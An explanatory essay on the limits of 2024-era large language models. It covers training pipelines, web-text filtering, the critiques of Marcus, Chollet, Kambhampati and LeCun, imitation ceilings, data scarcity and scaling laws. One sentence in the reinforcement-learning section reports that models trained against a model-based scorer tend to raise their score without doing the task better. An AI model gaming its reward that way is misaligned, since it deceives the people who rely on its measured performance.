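# Limitations of Large Language Models as of 2024 and Their Dependence on Web Text

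## How large language models are built and what they are trained on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In 2024 the best models could write a readable essay or working code, but they failed at planning, recalling facts, some simple arithmetic and unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. Their developers had trained them mostly on text from the web, including Reddit threads. Some researchers blamed the failures on the method of predicting text, others blamed the text itself, and others thought the technology was simply at an early stage. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a model is built.

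### Tokens, parameters and prediction

Before a model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. In English, a token is about four characters long. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, and 3.17 for Llama 2.

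The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. (By July 2026, the largest model with freely downloadable parameters, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion.) The network takes the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with each word as one token. After the first five words, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.60, "Sydney" 0.25, and everything else 0.15. (These figures are invented.) The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. For "Canberra" the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly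 in the direction that reduces the penalty. Over a whole body of text, training minimises the average of −ln p(next token | preceding tokens).

If the web page had read "Sydney", the penalty would have been 1.39, and the same step would have made "Sydney" more likely. The procedure measures how well the model predicts the text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true.

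To write, the program picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two main stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both, and is one of the fuller public accounts of a leading model from that year. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Meta pretrained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

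A model picks up grammar, style and most of its knowledge of the world during pretraining. It is still awkward to use at this stage because it continues text as a document might, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Meta's team did this in several rounds. They trained the model on example answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also had the model write several answers to the same prompt and kept the best, and they used pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the other less so. The team also saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning at this stage, so an assistant's strengths and weaknesses can't be inferred only from the web text it was trained on.

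### Training on checkable answers

A reasoning model goes through further post-training that teaches it to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while the full o1, with the largest allowance of computing time, solved 74%. The preview released to users solved about 45%.

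OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted the following week that the company had published little explicit information on how the training worked.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by a final answer. A simple program checked the answers by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping to the required layout, but did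 not grade its reasoning.

The procedure then scored each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same problem from the attempt's own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 such steps with 32 problems in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew longer and began to include checks of earlier work and alternative approaches, although the team had trained it on no worked examples of reasoning before this stage.

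In pretraining, the target is always a token that somebody already wrote. This method has no target text and judges only the result, so the model can arrive at solutions that appear nowhere in its training data. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. Training on human ratings also uses a reward, but it comes from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the newer method as the same objective without that second model. The newer method became central to the leading systems of 2024 to 2026, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

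The method still depends on pretraining. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each scores the same as the average and the scores don't indicate how to improve the model, so the pretrained model must already be able to succeed sometimes. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which doesn't exist for writing and similar tasks. When a model scores the answers instead, the model in training tends to find ways to raise its score without doing the task better. The finished DeepSeek-R1 therefore combined automatic checks with conventional post-training, which used 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared.

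### From web page to training text

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, crawls the web at large scale and gives the archive away. Most known pretraining sets draw on it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gathered everything in Common Crawl from before 2023 so that researchers could test ways of choosing training text. The pool holds 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.

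A saved page is mostly code, menus and cookie notices, so the next step is to extract the text. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but Li and colleagues found that models did better on a set of standard tests when trained on text extracted afresh with stricter tools. Meta's team wrote its own extractor and took special care with pages containing mathematics, where a formula is often an image and its only text version is in the image's text description.

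The next step is removing duplicates. Some documents occur millions of times, as *LLM360 K2* (2025) notes, and a model trained repeatedly on the same passage tends to memorise it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's team kept one copy per web address and one document from each set of near-duplicates, then deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Deleting lines also removed some good text that happened to be common, but the team kept the rule because its models scored better with it.

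Developers then filter the remaining pages. Simple rules remove pages with long repetitions, unusual distributions of tokens or many obscene words. After that, developers usually apply a quality filter, a small classifier that scores each page on how closely it resembles examples that someone chose, or on how well another model would be likely to rate it. Meta's team tried one classifier trained to recognise text that Wikipedia would cite, and others trained on the judgments of Llama 2, an earlier model, about whether sample pages met a written description of quality. Li and colleagues trained their classifier partly on popular Reddit posts.

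Li and colleagues kept only the top tenth of the documents that reached their classifier. The whole pipeline reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, about 1.6% of the pool. These models therefore learned from a small, heavily selected part of the web.

The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will be trained on. They often test candidate mixtures on small models first. For Llama 3, Meta's team reduced the share of subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

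### The models of 2024 and their undisclosed data

Most of the evidence from 2024 concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5, Meta's Llama 3 and, from September, OpenAI's o1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Several were close in ability at the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 87.3% for the largest Llama 3, 89.1% for GPT-4o and 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Llama 3 scored close to the other two and is the best documented of the three, it is a reasonable guide to how they may have been built, although models with similar scores can be trained differently.

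Developers mostly do not disclose their training mixtures, and Meta's papers became less specific over time. *LLaMA* (2023) broke down its 1.4 trillion tokens by source. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training set, reproduces the breakdown: 67% Common Crawl, 15% C4 (itself a cleaned extract of Common Crawl), 4.5% each for GitHub code, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% scientific papers, and 2% the question-and-answer site StackExchange. About 82% of the mixture therefore came from Common Crawl, either directly or through C4. Five months later, *Llama 2* (2023) described its data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The Llama 3 paper gives shares by topic but not by source.

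The other companies were no more forthcoming. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) mentions public data, mostly from standard datasets and web crawls, and material from partners, such as paywalled archives, all of it up to October 2023, but gives no proportions. Anthropic describes Claude's training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, licensed data and contributions from users and paid workers, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on openness, and its questions include what their five largest public datasets are and which web crawler they use, according to *What Carries Forward?* (2026). None of the statements above answers these questions.

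This limits what anyone can show about the effect of web text on a model like GPT-4o. Outsiders can't remove Reddit from its training data and retrain it. They can run such experiments on small models with open data, and the largest model that Li and colleagues trained had about 7 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the largest Llama 3. Anyone making claims about the big commercial models has to extrapolate from these smaller ones.

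The first question is where the models of 2024 failed, and which of those failures remain in late 2026. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models between 2022 and early 2025. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalization and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The second question is how much web text contributed to these failures, compared with the training method or the stage that the technology had reached. The third is what follows for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Meta's team hoped that the release of Llama 3 would speed a responsible path towards AGI, but people already disagreed about whether a system with the failures of 2024 was on such a path at all.

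## The view that the failures come from the method

In 2024 several well-known researchers argued that next-token prediction would not lead to general intelligence, however much text and computing power developers put into it. They included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google; Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University; and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. The opinion was common outside this group too. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted the researcher Jeremy Howard, who thought that "pretty much" everybody, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, agreed that the language models of the day were not a path to superintelligence.

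Marcus objects to neural networks in general, unless developers combine them with explicit rules. LeCun objects to any system that only writes one token after another. Chollet and Kambhampati object more narrowly to trained models that answer from what they have stored and neither adapt to the problem nor reliably check their answers. These differences began to matter in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. Such models still write token by token, but they have learned partly from checked answers, so they are only partly the kind of system the critics had in mind.

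### Generalizing beyond the training data

Marcus argues that neural networks generalize to cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on cases that don't. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), he traces this argument to his 1998 paper, which showed that multilayer perceptrons, ancestors of today's models, failed at simple mathematics and sentence prediction when the test items were out-of-distribution (unlike the training examples).

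For example, a network might be trained to copy binary numbers using only examples that end in 0. Two rules fit these examples perfectly: copy every digit, or copy all but the last digit and write 0. Training penalises only errors on the examples, so it does not favour the first rule. A network that learns the second will turn 1011 into 1010. A person who had seen the same examples would probably guess that the task was copying.

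In 1999 Marcus reported an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. If infants can do this with so little experience, training the networks on more examples of the same kind may not fix the problem.

The training data of a language model covers so much that most ordinary questions resemble something in it. Marcus argues that this makes the model look more general than it is, because it can solve the easy version of a problem without having learned the rule. His example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One short procedure solves it for any number of discs, so success with four discs and failure with eight suggests that the model never learned the procedure. However, four discs take at least 15 moves and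 eight take at least 255, so a model that had learned the procedure could still fail with eight by making an error along the way. Marcus wants neural networks that work better with symbols, the explicit rules and variables of conventional software, which apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher standard than matching people, and a model that falls short of it may still generalize about as well as a person does. The argument is also hard to test on commercial models with undisclosed training data, because a critic can attribute a failure to novelty and a success to a training example that nobody outside the company has seen.

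### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's case rests on a definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Efficiency depends on the knowledge built into the system (its priors), the amount of practice it has had (its experience), and how far the task departs from what that practice covered (the generalization difficulty). If we leave out the weights that he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, the measure is roughly:

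intelligence ≈ average over a range of tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

If two chess programs start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. With unlimited training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, so a high score on a known task is weak evidence of how well the system would learn another one.

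Chollet uses the same distinction to answer the complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with a general ability that would also help with other tasks. This is why skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. A program can reach the same skill in another way, in which case the skill may reflect the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

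In a dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This matters for claims about AGI. If the test is how much intellectual work a system can do, a system could qualify by having a vast stock of skills, even if it had learned them very inefficiently.

In June 2024 Chollet applied the theory to language models in a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a model as an "interpolative memory" that holds many small programs, each a way of solving one type of problem. Given a question, the model fetches the program that fits and fills in the new values. When no stored program fits, a solver has to build a new one from pieces of the old ones, and Chollet thought language models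 were very poor at this. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the web, but failed with nine, although the procedure is the same.

Patel asked why this should matter if the training data covers everything. Chollet answered that it can't, because the world keeps changing and people meet small novelties every day. Memorization can automate a great deal of work as long as it stays the same. Patel then brought up Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary included in the prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its training data. This reply is weak, since one could say it of almost any success. His better answer was that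 if models could assemble new programs, they would do well on the puzzles in his benchmark, ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Children can solve many of them, but the language models of the time mostly could not.

Chollet also conceded that people rely on memorized patterns most of the time, and that pure pattern matching and pure reasoning are two ends of a spectrum. But he denied that larger models were moving along it. At the AGI-24 conference in August 2024, he proposed in *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* that deep learning be combined with program synthesis, a search for a program that fits the given examples.

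### Retrieval, planning and world models

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, also treats a language model as an unreliable kind of memory, and calls the models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the nth token from the n − 1 tokens before it, and he puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at roughly n = 3,001. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely completion one token at a time, a process he calls approximate retrieval. He attributes both the models' inventiveness and their false statements to this rebuilding, which mixes pieces from many sources.

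A planner must know which actions are available, what each requires and what each changes. It must then arrange them so that no step undoes or blocks another. The web contains plenty of information about actions, so a model can write a convincing wedding plan, but a conflict such as the caterer needing the hall while the band is setting up can go unnoticed if nobody carries the plan out. Arranging the actions usually takes a search through possible sequences, which next-token training does not require a model to do. When Kambhampati's group replaced the names of objects and actions in planning problems, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, GPT-4's results fell steeply.

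He finds fault with each of the usual remedies. Training a model on more planning problems may improve its guesses, but in his view this only turns planning into another retrieval task. If a person keeps telling the model to try again until the plan works, the person is doing the checking. For many problems it is easier to verify a solution than to find one, so asking the model to criticise its own plan could help, but only if the model actually performs the verification rather than retrieving a plausible verdict. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that the language model suggest plans and that separate software with an explicit model of the problem check them.

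LeCun's account of what is missing overlaps with this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a world model can plan in a new situation by trying out sequences of actions internally and choosing one that leads to the goal. He argues that a pure language model does no such search, so developers have to train it for every situation it might encounter. Experts can write model answers to the common questions, but the system "suddenly looks totally stupid" on the long tail of questions that always remain.

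LeCun doubts that prediction in the style of language models will produce a world model. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can give every possible next token a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. LeCun instead proposes training a network to discard the unpredictable detail and predict the abstract description that remains.

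### Errors that compound

LeCun has also argued from simple arithmetic. His target is autoregressive models, the technical name for models that write one token after another. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide on which he set out the consequence. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, and an answer that has gone wrong never recovers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

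P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun granted in a thread, reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that better training reduces the error rate e, but in his view it can't remove the problem. If the error rate falls tenfold, the model can write an answer about ten times as long with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. On his slide, he described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

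The algebra is right. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions it needs, which are that the error rate is the same at every position and that errors are independent and unrecoverable. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

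Independence is a strong assumption because errors tend to cluster. A model may get much of an answer wrong if it misreads the question, but make no mistakes if it reads it correctly. If 5% of a model's 100-token answers contain 20 wrong tokens each and the rest contain none, the average error rate is 1%, as in the first row of the table, but 95% of the answers are correct instead of 37%.

The third assumption matters more. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of being wrong then falls as the text gets longer, which the formula rules out. Miranda suggests a different model, in which an answer moves between two states, on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability a at each token and returns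 with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r ÷ (a + r). With a = 0.01 and r = 0.05 (invented figures), that is about 83%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. Setting r = 0 gives LeCun's formula. So the argument is strongest where a single early mistake spoils everything after it and nothing reveals the mistake, and weakest where the model or another program can check the work as it goes.

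Another participant in the LessWrong discussion defended a version of the argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues text that it partly wrote itself. Each token takes it slightly further from the human text it learned from, and the probability that a human source would have produced the whole passage shrinks exponentially with length. The model has few examples of how to continue such text, so it has to generalize further and further. An opponent replied that any particular long text is improbable, even a sensible one, and that what matters is whether each step makes sense given the ones before. The defender admitted to being "less and less convinced" that the models were doomed, but expected them to do worst in kinds of writing where people don't publish their drafts and corrections, such as scientific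 papers.

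## The view that human web text sets the ceiling

Another explanation for language models' failures in 2024 is that their training data limited them. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text that people wrote, so it can seem obvious that the model will never know or do more than those people did. Even if this is true of a pretrained model, it could be false of the systems that developers build by training the model further or connecting it to other software, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

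### Imitation

The simplest argument for this view is that a model that learns to predict human text may come to match people, but it is unclear how it would surpass them. Patel raised this argument with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a March 2023 interview.

Under certain assumptions, this argument is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine k people answering questions, with each person equally likely to answer any given question. Person i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The model with the lowest training penalty is then the average of all the people:

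f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

If each answer earns some reward, the model's expected reward is the average of the people's expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best person's. More data doesn't help, because a model that has learned perfectly from a mixture of good and bad answers will give good and bad answers in the same proportions.

The theorem assumes that the program picks answers with exactly the probabilities the model computes. Users and developers can change this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the model's probabilities. As the temperature falls towards zero, it picks the most probable option more often, which works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data.

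In a hypothetical chess position, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model trained on their games plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, because only 10% of players chose each blunder.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict game records written as text. The models had no access to the rules or a board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

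At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player they had learned from. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably those where a weak player could easily make a game-losing mistake.

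The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. They support this with their finding that moves in the training games became less varied as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly in openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

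Voting removes errors only when people make different ones. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% see it, a model at a temperature near zero falls into it every time and does worse than the average player. The same goes for a misconception that most web pages repeat. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* illustrates the favourable case with Francis Galton's ox. The median of 787 guesses at the animal's weight was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The guesses were about as likely to be too high as too low. If the ox's thick coat had misled everyone in the same way, the median would have been wrong too. The post concludes that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd, which is higher than the ability of a typical member.

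The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question, but people tend to write about what they know, as Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. A model that predicts the typical answer will therefore discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist, and no single person can do both. It will also discuss astrology like an astrologer, so this specialization helps only where the people who write most about a subject understand it.

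So a model pretrained only on human text can beat the average person, and even the best single person across a range of questions. Beating the best person on each question is much harder, and this is what people usually mean when they ask whether AI can go beyond human knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that models can do this, since their models only removed errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends the theory to models that combine the knowledge of different experts, but leaves out what it calls skill discovery. Models can combine knowledge in this way if their training data is varied enough and includes examples of such combinations.

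Sutskever thought that prediction could go further. He told Patel that to predict text well, a model has to understand what produced it, including the people who wrote it. He suggested that the model might then be able to extrapolate what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. The claim that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it is reasonable. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a geometry proof in which the next symbol is the name of a point. A reader who knows only what proofs look like can guess that a point comes next, but a reader who has followed the argument knows which one. Training therefore rewards a model for following the argument.

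The second half is more doubtful. Training rewards the model for predicting what the author wrote, and if the author made a mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake. A model could understand more than the people who wrote its training text and still have learned to answer as they would.

Some text, however, mainly records observations of the world rather than people's opinions of it. Cunningham imagines a model trained on many astronomical observations that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would give the astronomers' answer, but it might use the pattern to give a better one if it were completing an observation with that date. When he revised the essay in April 2024, he knew of no clear real case. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) offers some support from small experiments, in which networks of the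 type used in language models recovered rules absent from their training data. It is still unknown whether ordinary training on language has the same effect.

### Coverage

Even a model that makes the best possible use of its text may learn little about things that people rarely mention. The best-known evidence from 2024 comes from models that link images with text, not from language models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 image-text models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, and 24 generated pictures from descriptions. Developers had praised such models for their "zero-shot" ability to handle categories they weren't specifically trained on. The researchers checked how often those categories had appeared in the training data.

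They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 standard tests. For each concept, they searched the captions in five training sets, used a separate model to search the images, and counted the pairs in which both the caption and the image contained it. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If b is 10 percentage points, each 10-point gain requires ten times as many examples. A model that recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples needs 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

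The researchers tested whether common concepts do better only because the training set contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. They examined a model trained on a set of 200 million examples with the 50 million most similar ones removed. Its performance fell, but the relationship with frequency remained. That relationship also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

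More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training sets. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each set, even though developers had assembled the sets differently, which suggests that the gaps come from the web itself. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image test. Some of this difference may arise because a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small snakes, however many pictures a model has seen.

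The gap appeared to narrow for larger models, so the number of examples a model needs is not fixed. Udandarao and colleagues also cite earlier studies that linked frequency to language models' performance on factual questions and arithmetic. The general pattern probably carries over to language models, but the exact curve may not.

Language models can also make up for having little training text on one subject with what they learned from others. Cunningham cites a study in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did fairly well in Catalan, although only about 0.02% of its training text was in that language. Presumably much of what it had learned in other languages carried over. Putting the missing material in the prompt can help too, as the grammar book did for Gemini 1.5.

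A model can also learn things that its training text never states outright. Cunningham notes that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't explain it. An editor may be unable to say what makes a paragraph good, but thousands of edited paragraphs contain evidence of it. The coverage argument is strongest for isolated facts, which a model can't infer from anything else, and for skills that leave few traces in writing.

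### Finitude

If each improvement takes ten times as much data, the size of the web begins to matter. Sutskever made this point in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reported Sutskever's prediction that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". Sutskever said that computing power was still growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". He had already told Patel in the 2023 interview that there was still plenty of data, but that it would run out one day.

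He compared data to fossil fuel, according to The Decoder. The comparison is imperfect because training doesn't use up text. But repeating the same text adds no new knowledge, so a model gains less from each further pass.

Sutskever still expected AI to keep improving. In the same talk he said that superintelligent machines would "obviously" come, and he suggested ways around the data shortage, such as having models generate new training data or compare several answers before choosing one. But training on synthetic data can lead to model collapse, in which successive generations of models lose variety and accuracy, and comparing answers helps only if the model can tell which is better.

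The argument also assumes that developers can't get much more out of the text they have. People learn from far less text than models do. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day reads about 550 million words in fifty years, or about 730 million tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 20,000 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough because people also learn by looking and doing, but it suggests that web text is scarce only because current models learn from it so inefficiently.

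Sutskever himself had moved towards this view by November 2025, when Patel interviewed him again. He still called the data "very clearly finite", but he thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it could hardly explain their ability to learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning.

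### Learning from more than text

All three arguments concern what a model can get from human text, and since late 2024 developers have relied increasingly on other sources. Training on human ratings partly reduces the dependence on human text. People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written, so the limit shifts from what people can produce to what they can judge. Cunningham describes a model trained this way whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been aiming at the qualities the raters were told to look for.

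Training on automatically checked answers, as with DeepSeek-R1, goes further, because the reward doesn't depend on resemblance to human text. The method has no built-in limit at the human level, although DeepSeek's results don't show a model surpassing people. In chess, the models that learned from weak players could only remove those players' errors, whereas AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, far surpassed the leading conventional engines.

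AlphaZero could do this because the rules of chess determine who has won. Tests and known solutions provide a similar check for much of programming and mathematics, but nothing comparable determines whether a history of the First World War is insightful or a business strategy is wise. Text still matters even where checks exist, because the pretrained model must already succeed occasionally. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power. Sutskever said in 2025 that each long attempt yields relatively little learning. He also said, based on posts on Twitter, that companies were now using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

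The stronger claim, that human text limits every system built on a pretrained model, therefore fails wherever answers can be checked reliably and the model can make some initial progress. In other cases, much depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over. If models generalize as badly as Sutskever thinks, those skills may carry over only a little, and a large share of intellectual work would still be limited in practice by what people have written and can judge.

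## The view that the failures are temporary

Many of the people building language models in 2024 knew how badly the models could fail, but expected more computing power, better training and tools to fix most of the failures. The history of the models gave them some reason to expect this. As Bowman recounts in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's first GPT could label texts but generally couldn't write coherently, GPT-2 wrote reasonably well, and GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of tasks. The three models had nearly the same design and differed mainly in scale. Training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation as training the first GPT.

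### Scaling laws

Researchers had also found that larger models improve in a regular way, which they call a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty per token that pretraining reduces. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always tell which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

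To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives this model a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, which reduces that term to 0.134 and the loss to 1.91, a drop of 1.5%. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 14.8%. The next doubling helps a little less, and unlimited text would only bring the loss of a model this size down to 1.77.

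These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

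With these constants, doubling Chinchilla's training text lowers the loss by 0.017 instead of 0.029. More text therefore helps less under the correction, although the constant 2085.43 is very uncertain.

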